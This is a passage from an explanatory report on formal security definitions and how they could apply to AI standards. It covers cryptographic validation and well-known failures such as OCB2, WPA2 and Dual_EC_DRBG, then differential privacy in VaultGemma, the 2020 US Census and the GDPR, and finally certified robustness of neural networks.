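For general-purpose encryption and key exchange, the target was IND-CCA2 (indistinguishability under adaptive chosen-ciphertext attack). This is the harder form of the guessing game for encryption, in which the attacker may request the decryption of any ciphertext except the one he has to crack. In the variant for key-exchange algorithms such as ML-KEM, the attacker sees an encrypted key together with either the real key or a random string, and has to tell which it is. Real servers have accidentally given attackers a version of this power to request decryptions. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher showed that an attacker could decrypt a recorded SSL session by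 sending a server about a million altered messages and noting which ones it rejected as badly formed.

The target for digital signatures was EUF-CMA, "existential unforgeability under chosen-message attack". The attacker may obtain signatures on any messages he chooses, and he wins if he then produces a valid signature on any other message, even a meaningless one. Meaningless messages count because the algorithm's designers cannot know which messages will matter to its users.

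NIST also set the numbers that these definitions leave open. Submitters could assume that the attacker obtains at most 2^64 decryptions or signatures. NIST set the bound on the attacker's computing at five levels, each defined by comparison with an existing algorithm. For example, an attack on a level 1 algorithm should need at least as much computing as trying every 128-bit key for AES, the standard encryption algorithm.

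NIST did not require submitters to prove their designs secure, though it took proofs into account. The definitions mainly settled which results counted as attacks, so dozens of teams could examine each other's designs by the same rules. This scrutiny mattered even for designs with proofs. SIKE, which reached the fourth round, had a proof that assumed a problem about elliptic curves was hard to solve. In 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru solved this problem, breaking SIKE's smallest version in about an hour on one processor core. In August 2024 NIST published ML-KEM and two signature algorithms as standards.

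### Checking products against the algorithm

Each of these standards specifies an algorithm step by step. The security argument applies to that algorithm, and a separate validation programme checks whether a product implements it correctly. NIST's server sends the product inputs and compares the outputs it returns with the correct ones. The pairs of inputs and correct outputs are called test vectors. If an algorithm uses random numbers, the test often fixes them in advance so that each input has only one correct output.

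A second programme, which NIST runs with Canada's cyber security agency, validates complete cryptographic modules under the FIPS 140 standard. Accredited laboratories check how the module stores keys, who may use it, whether it tests itself and, at the higher of the standard's four security levels, how it resists physical tampering. US federal agencies must use validated modules to protect sensitive information.

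This division of labour lets a laboratory test thousands of products without repeating the cryptographers' work. Its technicians don't need to understand IND-CCA2, because the standard replaces a question about every possible attacker with a check that two outputs are equal.

Test vectors can miss serious faults because they cover only a tiny share of possible inputs, and because a product can return correct answers while leaking its key through timing. They can also miss flaws in key generation. In 2017 researchers found that a library in Infineon's security chips chose its secret primes from far too small a set, which let outsiders work out many private keys from the public ones. The keys were valid and worked normally. Affected devices had both FIPS 140 and Common Criteria certification, and the flaw forced Estonia to suspend the digital certificates on about 760,000 identity cards.

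### OCB2, WPA2 and Dual_EC_DRBG

Even a perfect validation programme would not have helped with three well-known failures, because the fault lay in the standard.

OCB2 is a method of authenticated encryption that Rogaway published in 2004 with a proof of security. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) included it in a standard in 2009. In 2018 Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu published a forgery attack that always succeeds. The attacker obtains the encryption of a single two-block message of his choice and, with a few bitwise additions, turns it into a different encrypted message that the recipient accepts as genuine. Others soon extended the attack to decrypt messages.

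The definition and the underlying cipher were sound, but the proof contained a mistake. Rogaway had built OCB2 from a component that was secure only if the attacker never used it in two particular ways with the same setting. He assumed in the proof that OCB2 always met this condition, but it did not in the last block of a message. Nobody noticed the mistake for 14 years, and ISO then removed OCB2 from the standard.

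A machine-checked proof would very probably have exposed the missing step, but such proofs take a lot of expert time. Ma, Tsai and colleagues (2026) report in *ShannonProver* that those for ML-KEM took more than ten experts one or two years. Their system uses AI agents to write the proofs and a conventional program to check each step, so an agent's mistakes cannot make a false theorem pass. It finished a proof for ChaCha20-Poly1305, an encryption method used in TLS, in about five hours, compared with an estimated few months for experts. People still have to write the definition and the description of the scheme, and the checker can't verify that these are the right ones.

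The security proof for WPA2, the Wi-Fi security standard, was valid but did not cover how devices install keys. When a device joins a network, it and the access point exchange four messages to agree on a key. In 2005 researchers at Stanford proved that this handshake keeps the key secret and confirms both identities. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens broke Wi-Fi encryption without contradicting either result. The device answers the third message with the fourth and then installs the key. If an attacker blocks the fourth message, the access point sends the third again, and the device installs the same key a second time. This resets the counter that makes the encryption of every packet different. Two packets then have the same encryption stream, and the attacker can compare them to recover their contents.

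The proof modelled how the parties agree on a key, but not when they install it or what happens to the counter. Products were vulnerable because they followed the standard. Windows and Apple's iOS escaped the main form of the attack because they ignored the repeated third message, contrary to the standard. Software updates fixed the problem by preventing devices from reinstalling a key already in use. In 2020 Cas Cremers and two colleagues published a Tamarin model that included key installation and the counters, and proved that the repaired protocol resists the attack.

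Dual_EC_DRBG is a generator of random-looking numbers that NIST standardised in 2006. It uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q, and a secret number s, its internal state. It outputs most of the digits of the x-coordinate of sQ, and its next state is the x-coordinate of sP. In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out the danger. Suppose somebody knows a number d such that P = dQ. From one output he can recover sQ, after trying about 65,000 possibilities for the missing digits, and then calculate:

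d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

This gives the attacker the generator's next state, from which he can compute all later outputs and any keys made from them. Anyone who chose Q could have picked d first. NIST's document gave the two points without explaining their origin, and the US National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the design.

In 2006, before most products adopted the generator, Daniel Brown published an argument for its security that assumed Q was random, and he noted what could happen if it was not. In 2013 press reports based on documents from the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden suggested that the agency had planted a trapdoor. NIST advised against using the generator and later withdrew it. Nobody has published d, so the trapdoor is still unproven, but the risk was real. In 2015 Juniper disclosed that intruders had broken into the code of its firewalls. The intruders had replaced Q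 with a point of their own.

Conformity assessment made matters worse. The standard allowed makers to generate their own points, but according to OpenSSL's developers, a product could get its FIPS 140 certificate only if it used the points printed in the standard. OpenSSL's version of the generator repeatedly passed the validation tests despite a bug that prevented it from working at all in normal use.

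### What could replace the algorithm in an AI standard

Validation works for encryption because every maker implements the same short algorithm. An AI model's behaviour depends instead on billions of learned numbers, which would be different if the model were trained again from a different random start. A laboratory could use test vectors to check that a company is serving the same model that an assessor examined, allowing for small differences in output between processors. But this check would not show whether the model is secure, because there is no design proved secure for it to match.

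For AI, the training procedure could play the role that the algorithm plays in a cryptographic standard. Differential privacy works this way, as its proof covers how a procedure uses people's data and applies to whatever weights result. The assessor then has to check how the company trained the model, which the finished weights don't reveal. A proof could instead cover one particular file of weights. Robustness certificates do this for a single input at a time, guaranteeing that small changes to the input leave the output the same, though rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic can void them. Any change to the weights also requires a new proof.

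The part of an AI system most like a standardized algorithm is the ordinary software around the model. Suppose an AI agent handles email and can make payments, and a small program blocks any payment whose recipient came from an incoming message. A standards body could specify this program, researchers could prove that it enforces the rule, and a laboratory could check products with test vectors, regardless of the model's weights. The guarantee would cover only actions that pass through the program. If the agent has another way to send money, the case resembles WPA2, where the proof was correct but did not cover the step that the attack used.

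## Differential privacy and the legal meaning of anonymous data

Differential privacy is probably the best-developed formal definition that applies to the training of AI models. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced it in 2006 for published statistics, which can allow someone to work out one person's data. AI models create a similar danger because they can repeat training text word for word. Data protection law exempts anonymous information, so regulators need a way to decide whether a table or a model still reveals anything about a person.

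### What the definition allows an attacker to learn

The definition compares two runs of a procedure A that uses randomness. The first run uses a dataset D, and the second uses a dataset D′ that differs from D in one person's record. A is (ε, δ)-differentially private (epsilon, delta) if, for every such pair of datasets and every set S of possible outputs:

Pr[A(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) is in S] + δ

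According to *DP-SGD vs PATE* (2021), the comparison approximates the effect of one person opting out. If ε and δ are both 0, the output doesn't depend on the data, so it is perfectly private but useless.

An old survey technique shows how a procedure can meet the definition. A researcher asks people whether they have ever cheated on their taxes. Each person secretly tosses a coin and tells the truth if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they toss again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone who has cheated says "yes" with probability 3/4, and someone who hasn't says "yes" with probability 1/4. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, which is about e^1.1, so ε is about 1.1. No single answer proves whether that person cheated, but the researcher can still estimate the percentage who did. If 30% of people have cheated, about 40% will say "yes", and she can work back from the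 second figure to the first.

For an attacker, the definition limits how much the output can change his mind. Suppose he wants to know whether a clinic used Alice's record to train a model. With δ at 0, seeing the model can multiply his odds by at most e^ε:

| ε | Odds grow at most | Certainty, starting from 50% | Certainty, starting from 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 52.5% | 0.11% |
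| 1 | 2.7 times | 73% | 0.27% |
| 2 | 7.4 times | 88% | 0.73% |
| 8 | 2,981 times | 99.97% | 75% |

These limits hold however fast the attacker's computer is and whatever else he knows about Alice. Unlike most security proofs in cryptography, the proof of these limits doesn't assume that any mathematical problem is hard. But the limits cover only what he learns because Alice's record was in the data. If the model shows that smokers in her town often get lung disease, an insurer can raise her premium whether or not she was a patient, and the definition doesn't count this as a breach.

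The second parameter, δ, allows for rare failures. A procedure that publishes each person's full record with probability δ, and otherwise publishes nothing, satisfies the definition with ε = 0. With a million people and a δ of one in a million, it would expose one person on average. δ should therefore be far smaller than one divided by the number of people.

Privacy losses also accumulate. The National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) explains that the total ε for several queries is the sum of their individual values. Statisticians therefore speak of a "privacy-loss budget", which they divide among everything they want to publish.

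### Training a model with differential privacy

Developers usually train a neural network by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). For each batch of examples, the program calculates a gradient, which is a list of how to change each weight to do better on those examples, and then adjusts the weights a little. An unusual example, such as a page with somebody's phone number, can have a large gradient and leave a recognisable trace in the weights.

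Martín Abadi and colleagues modified this method in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016). In their version, DP-SGD, the program does the following:

1. It picks each batch at random, giving every example the same small chance q of selection.
2. It calculates a separate gradient for each example and "clips" it. If the gradient is longer than a limit C, the program shrinks it to length C.
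3. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds noise from a bell curve to every number in the sum. The standard deviation of the noise is σ × C, where σ is the "noise multiplier".
4. It divides the result by the batch size and updates the weights.
5. It repeats these steps, while an "accountant" (a formula or program) calculates the total ε for a chosen δ.

Clipping limits how much one example can change the weights, and the noise hides a change of that size. Selecting examples at random adds protection because the attacker doesn't know which batches included Alice's record.

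Different accounting methods can give very different values of ε for the same training. Abadi and colleagues give an example with q at 1%, σ at 4 and δ at 10^-5. After 100 passes through the data, the older method of combining losses gives an ε of 9.34, while theirs gives 1.26. After 400 passes, the figures are 24.22 and 2.55. In each case, both figures are valid upper bounds for the same model. If an assessor compares two products by ε alone, the difference may therefore come from the accounting methods rather than the products' privacy.

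The calculation also holds only if the training program does what the proof assumes. Many programs shuffle the data and go through it in order instead of drawing each batch at random, which requires a different calculation. A privacy audit, which attacks the model or the training procedure, may reveal that a developer used the wrong calculation, but it gives only a lower bound on the privacy loss.

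### VaultGemma and the protected unit

Google has released a 1-billion-parameter language model trained with differential privacy from the start. According to *VaultGemma* (2025), it was the largest openly available model of its kind. Google trained it in 100,000 steps, with about 518,000 pieces of text in each batch and a noise multiplier of 0.614. The guarantee is an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10^-10.

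The strength of this guarantee depends on the protected unit, which is the data by which D and D′ differ. The unit can be one record, everything from one user, or one piece of text. If a hospital holds thirty letters about the same patient and protects each letter with an ε of 1, the general bound for the patient is an ε of 30, which is too large to give the patient useful protection.

VaultGemma's privacy guarantee applies to sequences of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words). A long document fills several sequences, and some documents occur up to seven times in the training data. Google counts each repetition as a separate unit. For a sequence that occurs seven times, the general bound is an ε of about 14, which would let an attacker go from even odds to near certainty about whether the sequence was in the training data. The guarantee gives practically no protection to someone whose address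 appears on hundreds of web pages. Google could hardly have protected each person as a unit, because nobody knows which web pages concern the same person. A company that trains on its customers' messages can do so by grouping the messages by account.

VaultGemma was trained on 13 trillion tokens, or nearly 13 billion sequences, and its δ is slightly larger than one divided by the number of sequences. A procedure that picked one sequence at random and published it word for word would satisfy the same bound. DP-SGD doesn't fail like this, because its protection weakens gradually, but ε and δ alone don't show this. *(ε, δ) Considered Harmful* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual way of reporting guarantees is incomplete and potentially misleading. It favours Gaussian differential privacy, which has a single parameter, μ. This definition compares the attacker's task to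 seeing one number and guessing whether it came from a bell curve centred on 0 or one centred on μ. At a μ of 1, the attacker would guess right about 69% of the time.

Private training greatly reduces accuracy. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, VaultGemma scored 11%, compared with 40% for Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary Google model of the same size. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the most plausible continuation of a text, the scores were 39% and 61%. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, scored 6% and 48% on the same tests. Google says private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier.

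*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) measured the share of true claims in text written by language models. On AI topics, VaultGemma averaged 43%, compared with 52% for Gemma 3 1B. On science topics, the averages were 40% and 50%. Some of the gap may have causes other than differential privacy, because Google trained VaultGemma on the data for the older Gemma 2 and with shorter sequences.

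In return, VaultGemma doesn't seem to memorise its training text. Google took about a million pieces of that text, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each and checked whether it produced the next 50. All the ordinary Gemma models did so for some of the texts, but VaultGemma never did, even when Google counted near matches.

Developers can avoid much of the burden of DP-SGD by applying it only to fine-tuning, the later and shorter stage of training on specialised data. The VaultGemma team warns that this can create a false sense of security, because the model may already have memorised personal details in the first stage. A rule that requires differential privacy would have to specify which stages of training it covers.

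### What NIST asks an evaluator to check

A vendor of differential privacy software may promise that nobody can ever re-identify a person in the database. NIST gives this example to explain why it published guidelines for judging such claims. Near, Darais and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, also known as SP 800-226, arrange the things to check in a pyramid, where each level depends on those below it. Nextgov's *NIST issues guidance on a mathematical approach to data privacy* (2023) describes the levels in the draft:

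- At the top is ε, the strength of the guarantee. The evaluator also needs the protected unit, since ε means little without it.
- In the middle are the algorithms and their correctness. The evaluator asks whether there is a proof for the method and whether the software follows it.
- At the bottom are data collection and security, including who can access the raw data and whom the system has to trust.

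The guidelines also list "privacy hazards", which are common mistakes in putting the mathematics into practice. In slides about the draft, NIST points out that a hacker who breaks into the server can read the stored data regardless of ε. NIST also warns in the slides that noise affects small groups more and can create or amplify bias. For example, an error of ten people hardly matters in a city but can double the apparent size of a minority in a village.

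The guidelines set no maximum ε because, according to NIST, there is no simple answer to how an organisation should balance privacy against usefulness. A single limit would also be easy to game. If a rule required only that ε not exceed 2, a company could meet it with less noise by cutting its training text into shorter pieces and protecting each piece. The people in the data would be no safer, because each person's data would be spread over more pieces. A regulator could reasonably set a number for one type of product, such as models trained on hospital records, if it also specified the unit of data protected, δ and the privacy accounting method.

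### The 2020 US Census

The 2020 US census, the largest official use of differential privacy, shows how hard it is to agree on that number. US law requires the Census Bureau to keep individual answers confidential. The Bureau had added noise to some data for decades, and in 2020 it moved to a system based on differential privacy. Its officials argued that faster computers and commercial databases had made it easier to re-identify people in supposedly anonymous statistics. *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm* (2022) describes how the system adds noise to counts and then builds a consistent set of records from the noisy counts. As a matter of policy, the Bureau kept some counts exact and left them out of the privacy accounting, so the formal guarantee doesn't cover them.

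The Census Bureau's early demonstration data used an ε of 4.0 for persons and 0.5 for housing units. Users complained of distorted figures for small areas and for racial and ethnic groups. According to the California Department of Finance's *Disclosure Avoidance Through Differential Privacy*, the Bureau then adopted an accuracy target for areas with at least 500 people, where the share of the largest racial or ethnic group had to be within 5 percentage points of its share in the original count at least 95% of the time. The Bureau's *New Demonstration Data Will Feature Higher Privacy-loss Budget, Satisfies Redistricting Accuracy Targets* (2021) announced ε values of 10.3 and 1.9, chosen after more than 600 trial runs. In June 2021 the Bureau settled on 17.14 and 2.47, a total of 19.61.

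An ε of 17.14 would let an attacker's odds of a correct guess grow by a factor of about 28 million, enough to turn a 1-in-1,000 chance into 99.996% certainty. This guarantee is close to worthless. The real protection may be much better, because the figure describes the case where every published table reveals as much as possible to the attacker at once. The National Academies' report concludes that the protection achieved at such high values "is harder to know". In effect, the Bureau chose the accuracy it needed and accepted the resulting ε.

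This did not end the dispute over accuracy. Alabama sued unsuccessfully to block the method, and states used the noisy data to draw their voting districts. In October 2025 Senator Jim Banks wrongly claimed that the method had shifted seats in Congress to Democratic states. The Bureau added no noise to the state totals that determine how many seats each state gets. The historian and demographer Steven Ruggles makes the same point in Talking Points Memo's *How a Baseless, Right-Wing Social Media Panic Led to Dramatic Changes*.

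On 4 June 2026 the Commerce Department, which oversees the Bureau, banned "noise infusion" from all its statistical products. The order, reproduced in Desfontaines's *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, directs the Bureau to prefer "coarsening", such as rounding or merging categories, and to withhold figures only as a last resort. MTPR's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026) reports that a Commerce spokeswoman said indiscriminate use of noise had undermined confidence in the department's statistics, but gave no examples when asked.

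The order rules out differential privacy. If a method always produces the same table from the same data, and removing one person changes that table, the original table has a probability of 1 with her and 0 without her, so no ε can satisfy the definition. The Association of Public Data Users (2026) says in *Explaining Department Administrative Order* that modern methods are often more accurate than rounding. John Abowd, who led the 2020 system as the Bureau's chief scientist, expects most mapmakers to find coarsened redistricting data unusable. According to Talking Points Memo's *A Critical Census Bureau Survey Is in Limbo*, the Bureau published the first results of its main annual survey six weeks late and gave no date for the next ones.

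The confidentiality law stayed the same throughout. It requires a result but doesn't define that result, so one set of officials could read the law as calling for differential privacy and the next could ban the technique.

### A mathematical version of "singling out"

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about an "identifiable" person. According to one recital, a part of the preamble that guides interpretation, deciding whether someone is identifiable should take account of all the means "reasonably likely to be used" to identify them, such as "singling out". The GDPR doesn't define "singling out". Aloni Cohen and Kobbi Nissim proposed a definition in *Towards Formalizing the GDPR's Notion of Singling Out* (2019).

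In the game, a referee draws n records at random from a large population, and a procedure publishes information about them. The attacker sees the publication and writes a predicate, such as "a woman born on 15 March who has diabetes". The predicate isolates a person if exactly one of the n records satisfies it.

Isolating a record is weak evidence that a publication leaked information, because an attacker can do it by chance. In a dataset of 365 people, the predicate "born on 15 March" isolates somebody about 37% of the time, even if the attacker has seen no publication. Cohen and Nissim therefore consider the predicate's weight w, the chance that a random member of the population satisfies it. In a dataset of n people, an attacker who has seen nothing succeeds with probability at most n × w, which is tiny if w is far below 1/n. "Predicate singling out" means isolating a record with a predicate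 of negligible weight. A procedure is secure if no attacker can do this with more than negligible probability.

They then tested k-anonymity, a common method of anonymising tables that blurs details such as age and postcode until every row looks the same as at least k − 1 others. Suppose k is 5 and the table contains five identical rows for women in their thirties from one district who share a job, an illness and a dozen other details. Very few people in the population fit this description, so its weight can be negligible, yet it matches exactly five records. The attacker adds an arbitrary condition that about one in five people would meet, for example on the exact date of birth. The combined predicate matches exactly one of the five records with a probability of about 41%. For larger k the probability falls towards 37%, so raising k doesn't fix the problem.

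Differential privacy does prevent this attack. Imagine replacing one of the n records with a new one after the procedure has run. The attacker's predicate doesn't depend on the new record and matches it with a probability of only w. Differential privacy ensures that the original record can't do much better, with a probability of at most e^ε × w + δ. Over all n records, the attacker's chance is at most:

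n × (e^ε × w + δ)

For a million records, a w of 10^-12, an ε of 1 and a δ of 0, the limit is about 3 in a million. With the Census Bureau's ε for persons, the formula gives a number above 1, which doesn't limit a probability. The result therefore supports differential privacy with a small ε and δ, and a company can't rely on it merely because its product uses differential privacy.

If "singling out" means what Cohen and Nissim propose, their theorem contradicts regulators' earlier conclusion. In 2014 the Article 29 Working Party, which represented the EU's data protection authorities, wrote that k-anonymity removes the risk of singling out and that differential privacy "may not".

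The Working Party could answer that it meant something else by "singling out". The attacker in the example can describe a row that probably exists, but he doesn't know the woman's name or how to find her. If "singling out" means isolating a person by the details that k-anonymity blurs, k-anonymity prevents it almost by definition. Cohen and Nissim reply that isolation can lead to greater harm. This seems right when the attacker has access to other databases, but only courts can decide whether EU law adopts their definition of the term.

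Even a court that did so would not get a full test of anonymity, so the definition is more useful for rejecting a method than for approving one. Cohen and Nissim claim to capture only one aspect of the legal concept, and their definition doesn't cover other kinds of privacy failure. Security against singling out also doesn't "compose", meaning that an attacker who has two publications may be able to single somebody out even if each publication is secure on its own.

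### When an AI model counts as anonymous

The Irish authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the Working Party's successor, whether a model trained on personal data is itself personal data. The Board answered in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that information about people can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, so authorities have to decide case by case.

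For a model to be anonymous, the likelihood that somebody extracts a person's data from it directly must be "insignificant" for every person in the training data, and so must the likelihood that somebody obtains that data through queries, even by accident. If a company trains a model unlawfully but then makes it anonymous, the Board considers that the GDPR doesn't apply to the model's later operation.

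The opinion covers much of what a formal definition needs. It considers attackers with direct access to the model and those who can only send queries. Its threat model includes the cost and time of an attack, the available technology and the other information an attacker may have. Authorities may demand more testing for a public model than for one that only employees can use. But the opinion gives no number for "insignificant" and no procedure for calculating one.

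The Board tells authorities to check, "crucially", whether the developer used effective privacy-preserving techniques, and gives differential privacy as its example. It doesn't mention ε or the protected unit, and says that no item on its list is conclusive. It is more exact about testing, stating that a successful test against known attacks is evidence only of resistance to those attacks. It also wants the developer's documents to include the threat model. But it still refers authorities to the Working Party's 2014 opinion for the general meaning of anonymity, including the criterion of singling out, and doesn't mention Cohen and Nissim's result.

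VaultGemma would be a difficult case under this test. Google's finding of no memorised text is evidence about only one kind of attack. The formal guarantee covers every attack, but it protects sequences, while the Board's test concerns people. Learning that a particular web page was in the training data usually reveals little about anyone, but learning that someone's record was used to train a cancer clinic's model would reveal that they were a patient there. A developer relying on differential privacy in that case would do best to apply the guarantee to each patient's data as a whole, with an ε well below 2.

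EU law has since moved towards treating data as personal or anonymous depending on who holds it. In September 2025 the Court of Justice ruled in European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board that pseudonymised data can be personal for the organisation that holds the key but not for a recipient who has no reasonable way to identify anyone. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing a similar test into the GDPR. On this approach, the same language model might be anonymous for a customer who can only send it prompts but personal data for the developer, who still has the training text. An assessor would then need a separate threat model for each.

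## Certified resistance to altered inputs

Differential privacy limits how much one person's record can change a trained model, while a robustness certificate limits how much a small change to an input can change the trained model's output. The need for such certificates became clear in 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too small for people to see can make an accurate image classifier give a wrong answer. Researchers proposed many defences, but stronger attacks later broke most of them, as Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). A proof that no small change to an input can cause a wrong answer would end this cycle of defences and attacks.

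### The definition and the attackers it covers

A classifier f is robust at an input x, with radius r, if:

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ whose distance from x is at most r

The radius r is meaningful only if the distance measure is specified. Under the maximum distance (ℓ∞), an attacker may change every pixel, but each by at most r. Under the Euclidean distance (ℓ2), the square root of the sum of the squared changes must be at most r, so the attacker can make large changes to a few pixels or smaller changes to many. Cohen and colleagues calculate that an ℓ2 radius of 1.0, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, allows a change of 255 brightness levels to one pixel, 80 to each of ten, 25 to each of 100 or 8 to each of 1,000.

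The definition covers attackers who know every weight and have unlimited computing power, because no change within the radius r succeeds. As with differential privacy, the proof doesn't assume that any mathematical problem is hard to solve. But the definition covers only changes to this one input within r. It doesn't cover attackers who tamper with the training data or the weights, or who start from a different input.

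A robust answer can also be wrong. A classifier that calls every image a cat is robust at every input and every radius. Researchers therefore report "certified accuracy", the share of test inputs that are both classified correctly and certified. This figure is only an estimate for inputs the product receives later. A product can also compute a certificate for each new input. If an attacker has already altered that input by no more than the radius, the certificate shows that the original would have received the same answer.

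### Proofs about the network's arithmetic

One way to get a certificate is to analyse the network itself. The user gives a verification tool the network, a precondition (each pixel is within 2/255 of its value in this photo) and a postcondition (the score for "stop sign" is the highest). The tool proves that the postcondition holds for every input that meets the precondition, produces a counterexample, or stops without an answer. Airbus's unit proofs also use preconditions and postconditions.

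Many networks consist mainly of weighted sums, each followed by a ReLU, a unit that replaces negative numbers with 0. An exact tool considers two cases for every ReLU whose input could have either sign. Forty such units can produce 2^40 combinations, about a trillion. According to Cohen and colleagues, by 2019 exact methods could handle networks of up to about 100,000 units, and only when developers trained the networks in a way that limited what they could learn.

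A bounding tool works through the network layer by layer and calculates a range for each unit that is certain to contain every value the unit can take. This is faster, but the tool may fail to certify a robust input. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1, two units both copy it, and the output is the first minus the second. The output is always 0, but a tool that stores only a range for each unit gets −1 to 1.

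A zonotope avoids this error. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) defines it as a centre point plus a list of directions, each with a factor between −1 and 1 that sets how far to move along it. Both units in the example depend on the same factor, which cancels out in the subtraction. The best tools combine bounds with "branch and bound". When the bounds are too loose, the tools split the problem, for example into x below 0.5 and x above 0.5, and bound each part separately.

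### The 2026 competition

Research teams compare their tools each year in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on thirteen tools and 3,373 problems in the main track. Tools earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for an incorrect one. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 problems, or 94%. It also won in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). Vibecheck came second, solving 3,108 problems and getting none wrong. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code.

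The competition's ACAS Xu problems show how much the tools have improved. They cover 45 small networks, each with 300 ReLU units, that advise an aircraft how to avoid a collision. One property to be proved is that the network never reports "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The first proof attempts took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems with a limit of about two minutes each.

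Results for larger networks are harder to judge. α,β-CROWN solved all 18 problems for VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but the time limit averaged 20 minutes per problem, and some problems let the attacker change only one pixel. Another benchmark used two vision transformers, which have the same basic architecture as today's language models but fewer than 80,000 parameters. α,β-CROWN certified 123 of 200 images against changes of 1/255 per pixel. A tool called ACT, which came tenth overall, reported all 200 as certified and received full marks. The benchmark's designers had removed the images for which they could find an attack, so a false certification would probably have gone unnoticed.

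Time limits also affect certified accuracy. Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers with methods designed to make them certifiable. For one classifier, the verifier α,β-CROWN left 14% of the images undecided even with 1,000 seconds per image. A standard would have to fix the time limit and count undecided inputs as failures. Otherwise, two laboratories could report different figures for the same model.

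### Randomised smoothing

Cohen and colleagues get certificates without analysing the network at all. They turn any classifier f into a "smoothed" classifier g. To classify an image, g adds random noise from a bell curve with standard deviation σ to every pixel, runs f on many such noisy copies, and returns the most frequent class. A small change to the image shifts the noisy copies only slightly, so it can't change the vote by much. The certified radius, in Euclidean distance, is:

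R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here p is a lower bound on the probability that f returns the top class for a noisy copy. Φ⁻¹, the inverse normal, is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of the bell curve lies (counted from its centre). For a σ of 0.5 and a p of 0.99:

R = 0.5 × 2.326 ≈ 1.16

To derive the formula, Cohen and colleagues looked for the classifier that is easiest to fool among all those that return the top class with probability p. That classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. In the example, the boundary is 2.326 standard deviations from the image. After a change of size 1.0, which is two standard deviations, the top class still gets about 63% of the votes, and after a change of size 1.16 it gets half. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius without knowing more about f.

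Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so the laboratory estimates it. In their experiments, Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to find the likely top class, then 100,000 fresh copies to count how often that class came up. If it comes up 99,100 times, a standard statistical formula gives a lower bound of 0.99 with 99.9% confidence. At this confidence level, the procedure issues at most one false certificate per 1,000 uses on average, so a laboratory that certifies 1,000 images should allow for one. To be 99.9% confident that all 1,000 certificates are correct, it can lower the permitted chance of error to one in a million for each image, which reduces the radius in the example only to about 1.15.

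The number of copies also limits the radius. With a σ of 0.5, the radius cannot exceed about 1.9 even if all 100,000 copies agree, and a radius of 2.5 would take about 24 million copies. The certificate applies to g, not f, so the maker has to sell the smoothed version, which runs the network many times for every answer.

Adding Gaussian noise certifies resistance only to changes measured by Euclidean distance, though *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes work on other kinds of noise for other sets of changes. A Euclidean radius can also sound larger than it is. A change with a Euclidean size of 1.16, spread evenly over the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 colour image, alters each value by less than one brightness level.

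Smoothing works with networks of any size, and in 2019 it was the only certified method that had worked on full-size photos from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 categories. The first three rows of the table show Kaulen's networks, and the last three show Cohen and colleagues' results.

| Images | Permitted change | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (tiny photos, 10 categories) | 2/255 per pixel | 83.5% | 66.0% |
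| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per pixel | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet (small photos, 200 categories) | 1/255 per pixel | 41.2% | 27.8% |
| ImageNet | Euclidean, 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| ImageNet | Euclidean, 1.0 | 57% | 37% |
| ImageNet | Euclidean, 3.0 | 44% | 12% |

In 2022 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 71% on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5. They used an image generator to remove the noise before classifying each copy.

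### What an assessor can recompute

Certified resistance is one of the easiest security properties of AI models to check independently. An assessor who has the weights, the test inputs and the radius can check it with a tool of her choice. She doesn't have to judge whether an answer is harmful or, as with differential privacy, rely on the maker's account of the training. For smoothing, she should draw the noise herself, because the stated confidence no longer applies if the maker repeats the sampling until the result looks good.

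A counterexample is easier to check than a proof, because the assessor only has to run the network on it once. To accept a proof, she has to trust the tool, and eight of the thirteen tools in VNN-COMP 2026 had at least one incorrect result or missing counterexample. Researchers are working on tools that write out their proofs for a separate program to check, but Ladner and colleagues describe making this compulsory as a longer-term goal. In the meantime, an assessor would do well to run two unrelated tools.

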